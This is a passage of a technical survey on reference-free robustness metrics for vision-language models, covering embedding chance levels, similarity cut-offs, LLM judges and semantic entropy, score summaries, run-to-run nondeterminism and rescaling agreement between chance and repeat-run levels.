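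*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found that CLIP's text encoder loses about half of the information about a spatial relation when it condenses a one-sentence caption into a single vector, and keeps only 18% when the caption has five sentences. A wider encoder did no better. The image-to-caption score has a similar weakness. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) found that, across CLIP-type encoders, ordinary captions with "left" or "right" matched the correct image arrangement only 48 to 56% of the time, close to guessing. So neither of MMCBench's two scores is likely to change much if a model starts to confuse left and right.

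These problems are worse with longer texts. Michail and colleagues found that accuracy was about 15% lower for paragraphs in which only one sentence had changed than for single sentences. A detailed caption with one wrong fact poses the same problem.

Cao gives more weight to the vector components that respond to negation, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains encoders further on synthetic examples of negation and hedging. These remedies are partial because they address only the errors they target. Switching to a generally better encoder may not be enough either. Frias replaced the encoder in the failing check with the one that had done best in the controlled test, and it still performed at chance on new examples.

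Another option is to break captions into separate statements. Wang and colleagues use a language model to turn a caption into a list such as (car, two), (car, gray) and (street, winding), then compare lists by category, including objects, colors and counts. They compare against human captions, but the clean image's caption could be used instead. A change from two buses to three would then appear as a changed count, however long the caption is. The method depends on the parser and on a synonym list to match different words for the same thing. An added detail would still count as a difference unless the tester checks it against the image. Wang and colleagues make this check with CLIP, which is reasonable for objects but less so for counts and positions.

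### How similar unrelated captions are

Suppose a model's captions for clean and corrupted versions of the same images have an average cosine similarity of 0.77. Whether that is high depends on the chance level, which is the average similarity between the model's captions for unrelated images.

Captions of unrelated images are similar partly because models reuse the same phrases. For example, "The image shows a man riding a horse on a beach" and "The image shows a plate of pasta on a table" have a token F1 and a ROUGE-L of 0.43. Without the shared opening, both scores would be 0.20. The captions' ROUGE-L of 0.43 is twice that of the paraphrase in the table above.

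With embeddings, the chance level also depends on the encoder. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that the average cosine between random Reddit comments was 0.11 for mpnet and 0.52 for BGE, both sentence encoders, and 0.92 for DeBERTa, a language model not trained in sentence similarity. An agreement of 0.93 would therefore be excellent with mpnet but close to meaningless with DeBERTa. Chance levels are probably higher for captions written by one model to one prompt than for Reddit comments, which vary more in topic and style.

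Text length also affects cosine similarity. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths. Increasing the length from 10 to 150 words raised the average cosine similarity between different comments from 0.45 to 0.61 for BGE and from 0.90 to 0.97 for DeBERTa, while mpnet stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. With some encoders, then, a model can get a higher similarity score by writing longer captions.

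The evidence on length is mixed. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no component of its embeddings that correlated strongly with length and concluded that length alone was unlikely to shift the cosine much. But it examined components one at a time, and small effects in many components can add up. It also compared paragraphs with their own paraphrases, which is weak evidence about unrelated texts. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that the real cause is averaging different topics within a text, which tends to increase with length. If so, captions that list many unrelated objects would be affected most.

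A tester can estimate the chance level by shuffling. Instead of comparing the clean and corrupted answers for the same image, they compare the clean answer for one image with the corrupted answer for another. For $n$ images and one corruption $T$, the chance level is

$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}s\big(f(x_i,q),\,f(T(x_j),q)\big).$$

For 1,000 images this is almost a million comparisons, but cosines allow a shortcut, which Liu and Shu use for a single set of texts. Scale all vectors to length 1, and write $u_i$ for the clean and $w_i$ for the corrupted answer to image $i$. Then

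$$C=\frac{\big(\sum_i u_i\big)\cdot\big(\sum_i w_i\big)-\sum_i u_i\cdot w_i}{n(n-1)}.$$

The tester already has all these vectors from computing the agreement score, so the chance level costs practically nothing.

It is best to compute the chance level separately for each model and each corruption. Heavy fog, for example, may lead a model to write much the same vague caption for every picture, which would raise the chance level for fog only. Shuffling within one model's answers also keeps that model's typical phrases and caption lengths. *BERTScore*'s baseline does not keep them because it comes from random web sentences, which rarely begin with caption phrases such as "The image shows".

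Plain shuffling pairs long captions with short ones, whereas the two captions of one image are often of similar length. The tester can correct for this by swapping answers only within groups of similar length. Liu and Shu did this with their Reddit data to check Liu's earlier finding that conservative users' comments had become more alike after 2022, while left-leaning users' comments had changed far less. Replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

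The chance level can be high because of the test set as well as the model. In a set of mostly normal chest scans, many of the correct answers are the same, so shuffled answers will often match. If a model answers "yes" to 90% of the questions on both clean and corrupted images, two unrelated answers match 82% of the time ($0.9^2+0.1^2$). The chance level doesn't show whether this comes from the images or from a bias toward "yes", but it does show that an agreement of 0.85 on this test is barely above chance.

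### MM-R³ and the cut-off at 0.7

*MM-R³* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024) counts two answers as consistent if their embeddings, from an encoder in the Sentence-BERT family, have a cosine similarity above 0.7. Its main consistency score is the share of pairs that pass this threshold, and it also reports the average cosine similarity.

The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the model answers 3,516 reworded versions of questions about 760 images. In the second, it describes a place in two sentences from restyled copies of 1,332 photographs of landmarks and indoor scenes. Each photograph has four copies, one in grayscale and three in the style of a painting or mosaic. In the third, the model guesses what object is hidden behind lines or a colored shape, with three differently masked copies of each of 1,500 images.

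Chou and colleagues chose restyling over ordinary image changes because models may have seen ordinary changes in training. They compare the restyled copies with each other, not with the original, so the result is not quite an agreement score as defined here, but the comparison function works the same way.

Restyling can change what a picture shows, so 100% is not the right target. People who checked 300 restyled images judged that 86% had kept their meaning. If the other 14% led to different descriptions, and the changes were spread evenly, about a quarter of all pairs would contain at least one changed image ($1-0.86^2$). A model that described every picture faithfully might then score only about 74%. This estimate is rough because many of those descriptions would probably still pass the cut-off.

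For restyled images, an answer counts as correct if it contains the dataset's label for the place, such as "office".

| Model | Correct (%) | Consistent pairs (%) | Average cosine × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 79.6 | 77.1 |
| Gemini | 13.7 | 53.4 | 69.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 13.0 | 38.4 | 62.8 |
| MoE-LLaVA | 12.9 | 70.3 | 74.8 |
| BLIP-3 | 11.9 | 51.4 | 68.2 |
| LLaVA 1.5M | 10.5 | 50.1 | 68.5 |
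| GPT-4V | 9.7 | 52.6 | 66.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 9.0 | 26.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 8.3 | 23.1 | 53.3 |

BLIP-2 and MoE-LLaVA are almost equally accurate, but MoE-LLaVA has nearly twice as many consistent pairs. Chou and colleagues call BLIP-2's consistency "exceptionally poor", which is a bit overstated because two models do worse. The accuracy and consistency rankings are fairly similar (their Spearman correlation is 0.75), and BLIP-2 and GPT-4V account for most of the disagreement. The accuracy figures are very low, partly because a good description can easily leave out the exact label.

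The gap is clearer for hidden objects. BLIP-2 gave consistent answers in 82% of pairs but was right only 28% of the time, while Gemini was consistent in 45% of pairs and right 55% of the time. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.52. In a smaller test, even people were consistent more often (95% of pairs) than they were correct (66% of cases).

Models can give inconsistent answers even when the image stays the same. Chou and colleagues also asked each model the same question about the same image four times. For hidden objects, mPLUG-Owl2 was consistent in only 33% of these pairs, compared with 28% when the mask changed, so most of its inconsistency came from random variation in its answers.

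All eight models other than GPT-4o were less accurate but more consistent in the mosaic style than in grayscale. BLIP-2's accuracy, for example, fell from 17.0% in grayscale to 10.5% in mosaic, while its consistency rose from 40.7% to 48.4%. This may be because models give general descriptions when they can't make out the details, and general descriptions resemble each other. But a single style supplies only one answer per photograph, so it is unclear what the per-style consistency figures compare.

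### Raising consistency without raising accuracy

Chou and colleagues also trained an adapter, a small module that adds a few vectors in front of the input to the model's language component, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They trained it on examples from all three tasks, paired with correct answers. For hidden objects, it raised LLaVA's accuracy from 20% to 55% and its consistency from 26% to 62%.

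The gain in accuracy is impressive, but the gain in consistency depends on the starting point. The 26% matches LLaVA's result at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to the answers. In the main results, where the temperature was 0, the same model without the adapter had 68% consistent pairs. Setting the temperature to 0 would have improved consistency more than the adapter did, though accuracy would have been only 29%.

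The answers to one restyled photograph of an office show how the score can be misleadingly low or high. The original BLIP-2 mentioned an office in all four answers, along with a large window in two of them, a painting in another and a black and white photo in the last. Only the two identical answers passed the cut-off, so its consistency was one pair in six, or 16.7%. LLaVA with the adapter wrongly answered "living room" all four times and had a consistency of 100%.

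A later method also shows that consistency can rise much more than accuracy. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2025) describes briefly adjusting a model's weights for each test case so that its answers to the different versions agree, without using the correct answer. On restyled images, this raised Qwen2-VL's consistency from 61.7% to 99.1%, but its accuracy only from 21.1% to 22.6%. Anyone who saw only the consistency figures for these images would think that the model had become almost perfectly robust. The method helped more with reworded questions, where accuracy rose from 66.7% to 72.1%.

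### What the cut-off does to short answers

Chou and colleagues based the value of 0.7 on a benchmark of sentence similarity rated by people. On that benchmark's scale, as Cao describes it, 0.6 means that two sentences are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, and 0.8 means that they differ only in unimportant details. A cut-off between the two makes sense for human ratings but doesn't carry over to cosines, whose range varies by encoder. Cao found that sentence pairs rated below 0.2 by people had cosines between 0.6 and 1 with E5 encoders, which means many unrelated answers would pass.

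Even with a suitable encoder, short answers are less likely than long ones to reach the cut-off, because they have no surrounding text to raise the similarity. "Person" and "baseball player" may both be correct for the same hidden object, but their similarity is 0.54, so they count as inconsistent. For one-word answers, the measure comes close to exact match and penalizes synonyms and more specific terms.

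Long answers, by contrast, can pass as similar even when some lack the right label. MoE-LLaVA described the restyled office once as an artistic picture of a room and once as a clean and organized office space. Only half of its answers contained the right label, but all six pairs passed, with an average similarity of 0.82, because the descriptions mentioned desks, chairs and computers. Models also tend to repeat the question, as in "the masked region is". Chou and colleagues removed such phrases from the answers about hidden objects because they inflated the similarity.

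A cut-off also exaggerates differences between models when many pairs lie close to it. On the restyled images, GPT-4V's average cosine is about 3 points higher than BLIP-2's, but its share of consistent pairs is 14 points higher. That 14-point gap might well be different with a cut-off of 0.6 or 0.8.

No single cut-off would solve this. In Frias's tests, the best cut-off for pairs with similar wording differed from the best one for pairs with different wording by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the encoder and task. A tester who needs a cut-off should therefore choose it using answers like those in the test. One way is to take some of the model's captions, change a number or a position in half of them, and reword the other half. The tester can then check whether any cut-off separates the two groups. If none does, the average cosine has the same problem, because it averages the same numbers.

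## Asking a language model whether two answers mean the same

Measures based on shared words or embeddings have trouble distinguishing "two buses" from "three buses", so a tester may instead ask a language model, called the judge, to compare the answers. The judge receives the question and the two answers but not the image or a reference answer, so the score stays reference-free. A verdict of "same meaning" counts as 1 and "different meaning" as 0, or the judge can give a grade in between.

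The prompt can be very short. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), it contains only the question, the two answers, the sentence "Do Answer 1 and Answer 2 give the same answer to the question?" and a request to reply yes or no.

A judge that doesn't see the image can't always tell whether two answers mean the same thing. For example, "the man on the left" and "the man in the red shirt" may be the same person, depending on the picture. But a judge that sees the image may start marking the answers as right or wrong instead of comparing their meanings.

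### Why the judge needs the question

"Two" and "a pair" are equivalent answers to "How many dogs are there?" "A dog" and "an animal" are equivalent answers to "Is that an animal or a rock?" but not to "Which animal is that?"

Whether two answers mean the same can depend on the question. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a reading test, where "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" matched only because the question asked what types of teachers were retiring. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the single word "Paris" does not imply that the capital of France is Paris, because it isn't a statement, but it does when it answers "What is the capital of France?"

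### Two-way entailment and meaning groups

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar did not ask a judge for sameness directly. They tested whether each answer entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true as well. Their aim was to measure how uncertain a text-only language model is about a question, and the procedure works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (usually ten), with some randomness in its choice of words.
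2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing group. A small classifier, DeBERTa, reads the question with both answers and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, once in each direction.
4. If both labels are "entailment", add the answer to that group. If no group passes, start a new one.
5. When every answer has a group, add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy.

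The result is the semantic entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{c}p(c)\ln p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the total probability of group $c$. It is 0 when all answers share one meaning and grows as they spread over more meanings. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. As three separate answers they have an entropy of 0.94, but once the first two share a group, it falls to 0.33.

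Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used GPT-3.5 to test entailment between sentence-length answers. They also introduced a version that needs no probabilities from the model, in which $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. It is easy to apply to answers on clean and corrupted images.

For the photograph of three dogs, "two dogs", "two dogs" and "a pair of dogs" form one group, and "three dogs" forms another. The entropy is 0.56. The agreement, which is the share of corrupted answers in the clean answer's group, is 2/3. If the model had instead answered "two dogs" for the clean image and "three dogs" for all three corrupted copies, the groups would again have three members and one, so the entropy would still be 0.56, but the agreement would be 0. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer came from the clean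 image, so it can't replace an agreement score, though using it also avoids treating the clean answer as correct.

Entropy also tends to be too low when there are few answers, because rarer meanings may not appear. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found this bias at the usual sample size of ten. The share of matching answers doesn't have this bias.

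### Semantic entropy with changed images

*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) adapts semantic entropy to vision-language models by also changing the input. The method blurs the image at five strengths, has a small language model reword the question five times, and pairs the blurs with the rewordings in order from mildest to strongest. A language model then groups the five answers by two-way entailment. If the entropy is above 1, the method flags the model's original answer as a probable hallucination.

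With five answers and natural logarithms, an entropy above 1 means no three answers agree. The five do not include the original answer, from the clean image. So if the model answered "two dogs" for the clean image and "three dogs" for every blurred copy, the entropy would be 0 and the method would not flag the answer, although the agreement score would be as low as possible.

The spread of the five answers combines the effects of blur, rewording and random word choice. On 218 open-ended questions to LLaVA-1.5, the spread from random word choice alone correctly classified 72.5% of answers as hallucinated or not. Adding blur raised this to 77.1%, or ten more answers, and adding both blur and rewording raised it to 82.1%. But three other sets of blur strengths, also with rewording, reached only 74 to 76%, so some of the gain may come from a lucky choice of settings.

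*UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) groups a medical model's answers by meaning, separately for the original image and a noisy copy, and then contrasts how often each meaning occurs. This is closer to an agreement score. *VIHD* (2026) hides parts of the image inside the model and reports that answers to general questions, such as what kind of scan it is, change less than answers to detailed ones. A test set with many general questions will probably produce higher agreement for this reason alone.

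### Choices in setting up the judge

Corrupting an image often makes the model's answer vaguer. Whether that counts as a change depends on whether the test checks that the clean answer implies the vaguer one or the reverse. The table compares four answers on corrupted images with the clean answer "A brown dog is on the sofa."

| Corrupted answer | Clean entails corrupted | Corrupted entails clean | Both |
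|---|---|---|---|
| There is a brown dog on the sofa. | yes | yes | yes |
| A dog is on the sofa. | yes | no | no |
| A brown dog is asleep on the sofa. | no | yes | no |
| A brown cat is on the sofa. | no | no | no |

Requiring entailment in both directions is strict. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues describe a case where some answers gave the exact date a television service started and others gave only the year. The test put them in different groups, though the difference probably didn't matter for the question. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) measured the problem on 1,000 pairs, each containing the shortest and longest correct answers to one question, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that adds the year his book came out. A small entailment model gave these pairs an average entailment probability of 0.291 over the two directions. Ordinary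 pairs would score higher, since their answers differ less in length.

For short factual claims, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used a looser rule: two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would accept the first three answers in the table. An agreement score may be more useful if it reports entailment in each direction separately, to show how often corruption adds something to the answer and how often it removes something.

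Bulian and colleagues accept an answer that adds relevant information to the reference, but not one that omits important information. This rule makes sense when people have supplied a correct reference. It is harder to justify here because the judge can't check whether the added detail is in the picture.

The judge can also grade how close two answers are. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) uses the labels "same", "related" and "unrelated". The second answer counts as "same" if it names a more specific kind of the same thing ("dog", then "poodle"), but only as "related" if it names a broader category ("poodle", then "dog"). The *Credal* prompt also yields a grade, the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". But this grade measures the judge's confidence rather than how much the answers overlap, so the judge may be quite certain that two captions differ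 even if they share half their facts.

The order of the answers can affect the verdict even when the question is symmetric. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) found that swapping the order of two countries could change how similar a language model rated them, though not every difference was statistically significant. Always putting the clean answer first would hide this effect. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which covers grading answers against a reference, runs the judge in both orders and averages the results. With yes-or-no verdicts, an average of 0.5 means the two orders gave different verdicts. Two-way entailment doesn't provide this check because each direction is a different question.

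Running the same judge several times shows how much its verdicts vary, but the judge may make the same mistake every time. A judge from another model family is a better check, and *Did I See It or Think It?* includes one. The paper also shows how much the comparison function can matter for short answers. Exact matching accepted 22.0% of its pairs, the main judge 24.3% and an embedding comparison 29.6%. These figures are fairly close, but for one prompt the embedding comparison accepted 15.3% and the main judge only 5.3%.

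The number of comparisons may decide between these designs. With 29 corruptions, comparing each corrupted answer with the clean one takes 29 comparisons per image, while comparing all 30 answers with each other takes 435. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) saves calls by having the judge sort all the answers at once. The judge's prompt also includes an instruction to ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris" matches "Paris". Hedging may be the main thing that changes on corrupted images, and this judge would miss that change.

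### How often judges agree with people

People don't always agree on whether two answers match. Bulian and colleagues collected over 23,000 human judgements of answer pairs, excluding exact matches. Two people who rated the same pair agreed 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.84. One answer in each pair was a reference, whereas here both come from the model being tested, but the results still give some idea of how closely a language model judge can match human judgements.

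Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar checked their entailment test against 300 hand-labelled answers from each of two question sets, and it was right about 93% of the time on one and 95% on the other. When they raised the randomness until many answers were garbled, accuracy fell to 61% in a sample of 100. If heavy image corruption also makes a model write nonsense, the test could be least reliable where the answers have changed most.

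*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94% accuracy for the same kind of test. In most of the errors, the test treated two answers as different when they expressed the same lack of knowledge in different words. A language model did the first check and people then reviewed its labels, so they may have been more likely to accept those labels.

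McCabe and colleagues found lower agreement on questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". One person grouped 100 answers to each question by meaning. Where the person found more than one meaning, GPT-4o-mini as judge agreed with the person on 84% of pairs, and a small entailment model agreed on 85%. Where the person thought all the answers meant the same, GPT-4o-mini agreed on 80% of pairs, wrongly separating the other fifth, and the entailment model agreed on 89%. Grouping by embeddings, with a well-chosen cut-off, did about as well as GPT-4o-mini (82% and 79%).

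The small entailment model did not receive the question. This is only weak evidence against including the question, because the two judges also differ in other ways and the answers may have repeated enough of its wording for the model to compare them without it.

The most relevant test uses answers from vision-language models. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a judge and two experts scored 100 lists of five such answers on how the answers grouped by meaning. The judge's score matched the experts' on 66% of the lists and was within one point on 91%. That seems good enough for an average over many images, but not for deciding whether a particular answer changed.

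A simple formula shows what these errors do to an agreement score. Let $A$ be the true agreement, $\alpha$ the share of matching pairs that the judge calls different, and $\beta$ the share of differing pairs that it calls the same. The judged agreement is

$$\hat A=(1-\alpha)A+\beta(1-A).$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.06, a true agreement of 0.90 is measured as 0.85 and one of 0.80 as 0.76. The models keep their ranking if the error rates are the same for all of them, but the rates may differ between models. If a wordy model has an $\alpha$ of 0.20 because its extra details block entailment, its true agreement of 0.90 is measured as 0.73, which ranks it below a concise model with a true agreement of 0.80 and a measured agreement of 0.76.

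A tester can estimate both error rates for each model by labelling a few hundred pairs by hand, and then solve for the true agreement:

$$A=\frac{\hat A-\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

This takes some human work, but much less than writing reference answers, because deciding whether two descriptions of a scan mean the same thing is usually easier than reading the scan.

### Vague answers and refusals

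Judges can also be too lenient. *VISTA* (2026), which groups the answers of vision-language models, uses an entailment prompt that instructs the judge to ignore differences in detail and compare the core claims. This avoids the Darwin problem, but the judge may then treat "an animal" and "a dog" as the same answer. If a corruption mainly removes detail, such a judge will miss much of its effect.

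Some evidence on leniency comes from a related task, judging whether answers are correct. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were right about 96% of the time overall but only 62 to 66% of the time on ambiguous items, where most of their errors were lenient. A long prompt with examples cut the lenient share of all errors from 81% to 52%, but overall accuracy stayed about the same. Because the prompt can change how strict a judge is, agreement scores from different prompts are hard to compare, even with the same judge.

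Refusals need their own rule. If a model replies "I can't tell" to both the clean and the corrupted image, a good judge will label the answers as the same, and the model gets full credit without answering the question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues treated uncertainty as maximal when more than half of the answers contained words such as "unknown" or "unclear". For an agreement score, counting refusals separately is probably simplest.

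### When A matches B and B matches C

Grouping answers by meaning assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this assumption formally. The judging model's answers may violate it. For example, the model might classify "about ten people" and "about twelve people" as the same, and also "about twelve" and "about fifteen", but classify "about ten" and "about fifteen" as different.

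The procedure above compares each new answer only with the first member of each group, so the result depends on the order of the answers. If "about twelve" comes first, all three answers form one group and the entropy is 0. If "about ten" comes first, there are two groups and the entropy is 0.64. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar acknowledge the problem but say it was not noticeable in their data, which were mostly short factual answers. The problem is probably more common with captions, where meaning can shift gradually.

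*VISTA* compares every pair of answers and groups any that are linked by a chain of matches. The order of comparison doesn't affect the result, but a single wrong match can join two groups. Two groups of five answers have 25 pairs between them. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of these, independently, there is about a 40% chance that the groups merge. An agreement score avoids this problem if the judge compares each answer on a corrupted image directly with the answer on the clean image and forms no groups.

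### Splitting long captions into claims

Two-way entailment almost always fails for detailed captions, because each caption is likely to contain something the other lacks. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues had the same difficulty with short biographies written by GPT-4. They used a language model to split the biographies into 150 claims and to write questions that each claim would answer. They had GPT-4 answer each question several times and measured the semantic entropy of its answers to that question. Liao and colleagues likewise split medical reports into claims and wrote a question to verify each one.

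The judge can compare the captions of the clean and corrupted images claim by claim. Suppose the clean caption is "A man is standing to the left of two parked buses on a wet street", and the corrupted caption is "A man in a blue jacket is standing to the left of three parked buses." The corrupted caption makes five claims: there is a man, he is to the left of the buses, the buses are parked, there are three of them, and his jacket is blue. The clean caption supports the first three, contradicts the fourth, and neither supports nor contradicts the fifth. A single verdict on the whole captions would be "different", which is also the verdict a completely unrelated caption would get. The judge must also check the clean caption's claims against the corrupted caption to notice that the wet street is missing.

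The share of contradicted claims is probably the most useful of these numbers, because a model may add or omit a detail without misreading the image. But the judge must be able to compare a long text with a short claim. In *SeSE* (2025), BERTScore and DeBERTa did poorly at this, and GPT-5 was not notably better than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

The shares also depend on how finely the language model splits the caption. If it also lists "there are buses" and "the man is standing" as claims of the corrupted caption, the supported share rises from 3/5 to 5/7, although the captions are the same. Testers should therefore use the same splitting prompt for every model. Even then, a model that states many obvious things will tend to score higher.

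## From many comparisons to one number

The agreement score is the mean similarity over all the answers on corrupted images. A tester can summarize the similarities in other ways, and the choice affects which model looks more robust. A model's answers can also change between two runs on the same image, so the tester needs to know how often that happens before attributing a change to the corruption.

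### Four ways to summarize the same flips

Suppose a tester corrupts each of 10 images in 5 ways and compares answers by exact match. Of the 50 answers on corrupted images, 5 differ from the answer on the corresponding clean image. The table shows three ways those 5 changes could be distributed.

| Where the 5 flips fall | Mean agreement | Images with no flip | Agreement for the worst corruption |
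|---|---|---|---|
| All on one image | 0.90 | 90% | 0.90 |
| On five images, one per corruption | 0.90 | 50% | 0.90 |
| On five images, all in fog | 0.90 | 50% | 0.50 |

The mean agreement is the same in all three cases. The share of images on which the model's answer never changes distinguishes a model that fails on one odd image from one that is slightly unreliable on half of them. If agreement is lowest under fog, that score matters to someone whose camera will often be used in fog.

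In the multiple-choice test by Wani and colleagues, 7.9% of answers flipped, but 37.6% of images had at least one flip. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025, with 7% of perturbations against 36% of images. The two measures also ranked the changes differently. Scaling flipped more answers than shifting (7.9% against 6.2%), but shifting affected more images (16.8% against 7.9%). The two figures for scaling are equal, probably because each image had only one scaled version, while having several shifted versions gave the answer more chances to flip.

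The share of images with no flip is comparable only between tests with the same number of versions per image. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 slightly brighter or darker versions of each image in a set of physics questions. At least one version changed GPT-5.5's answer for 9.6% of the images and Claude Opus 4.8's answer for 21.7%. For GPT-5.5, this means that between 0.6% and 9.6% of the individual answers flipped, depending on whether one version of each affected image changed the answer or all 15 did.

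Models can also rank differently by their worst result than by their mean. In the accuracy tests by Saxena and colleagues, Molmo2-8B had the third smallest average loss of nine models on one benchmark, relative to how much the model gained from seeing the image. But it had the largest single loss, 33.9 percentage points, when a resampling step degraded the image. One drawback of using the worst result is that adding corruptions to a test can lower it but never raise it. Saxena and colleagues also count the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy, which depends less on one extreme case. A tester without labels could count the settings in which agreement falls below, for example, 0.8.

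Plotting agreement against severity shows where the answers start to change. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) uses a similar curve for the flip rates of text models. One model might have agreements of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40 at three levels, and another 0.80, 0.77 and 0.73. Both average 0.77, but the first is much more consistent up to the middle level. Each corruption needs its own curve because severity levels are not comparable across corruptions. The curve also may not fall steadily. For the Qwen3-VL models tested by Saxena and colleagues, glass blur lowered accuracy by 7.0 points at low severity, 5.6 at medium and 4.1 at high.

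### Answers that change without any corruption

Repeat-run agreement is the agreement between two runs of a model on the same clean images:

$$R=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}s\big(f_1(x,q),\,f_2(x,q)\big),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two runs. More runs give a steadier estimate. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026), a study of text answers, asks each question 30 times and averages the similarity over all pairs of answers.

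The most obvious cause of variation is sampling. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) compared a run at temperature 0.7 with a greedy run on the same images of bowel tissue. The two runs gave the same label for only 76.6% of the images. In that setting, an agreement score of 0.75 would be almost no evidence that corruption affected the model's answers.

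Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random choice of tokens but not all variation. Computers round arithmetic results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that commercial services process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

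According to *GYROval* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large language model and got 80 different texts. With software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch, it got the same text every time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the type or number of graphics processors can also change greedy answers, though calculating with more digits nearly removes the effect.

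Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the best measurements for vision-language models in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. After seeing four labelled examples, the models judged whether each of 198 portraits was real or AI-generated. At temperature 0, Kim and colleagues compared two runs with identical prompts, and two runs with different examples.

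| Model | Answers that differ, identical prompts | Answers that differ, different examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 14.4% |

Most of GPT-5.5's changes would have happened with an identical prompt. Without the identical-prompt runs, it would look much more sensitive to the examples than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same mistake is easy to make with corrupted images, and the flip rates that Jung and colleagues report for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may include some of this run-to-run variation.

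Other tasks show more variation. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times at temperature 0 on 43 videos of children playing. Between 16% and 37% of the videos changed label at least once, depending on the prompts and processing steps. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), two people ran the same models on the same eye-test charts. Their results matched on every chart for some models but on only half the charts for Grok in its fast mode.

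Models run locally can give fully repeatable answers. Jung and colleagues exactly reproduced all 1,040 answers in one setting, using greedy decoding, deterministic software and one image at a time. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found no variation in three open-weight models over 31 runs, while GPT-4o's accuracy varied slightly.

Accuracy can stay nearly constant while individual answers change, because changes from right to wrong offset changes from wrong to right, so the tester has to compare the answers themselves. In the portrait test, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points when the examples changed, although 29% of its answers flipped at least once in six runs. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) found the same pattern in text models that generate by diffusion.

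If a language model compares the answers, it can score the same pair differently from one run to the next. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) ran one such scorer, RadMatch, five times on the same pairs of reports. With its default sampling, only 10% of the pairs got the same score every time, compared with 82% at temperature 0.

### Rescaling between chance and repeat-run agreement

A corruption that has no effect should leave agreement at about the repeat-run level $R$. If it makes the answers unrelated to the image, agreement should drop to about the chance level $C$, which the tester can estimate by shuffling answers between images. The rescaled score gives the position of the agreement score $A$ between the two:

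$$A^{*}=\frac{A-C}{R-C}.$$

An invented model has a raw agreement of 0.77, a chance level of 0.45 and a repeat-run agreement of 0.95, so its rescaled score is $0.32/0.50=0.64$. A second invented model has a higher raw agreement, 0.80, but writes similar captions for every image, so its chance level is 0.62. With a repeat-run agreement of 0.98, its rescaled score is $0.18/0.36=0.50$. Since the chance level can differ between corruptions, it is better to rescale each corruption separately and then average.

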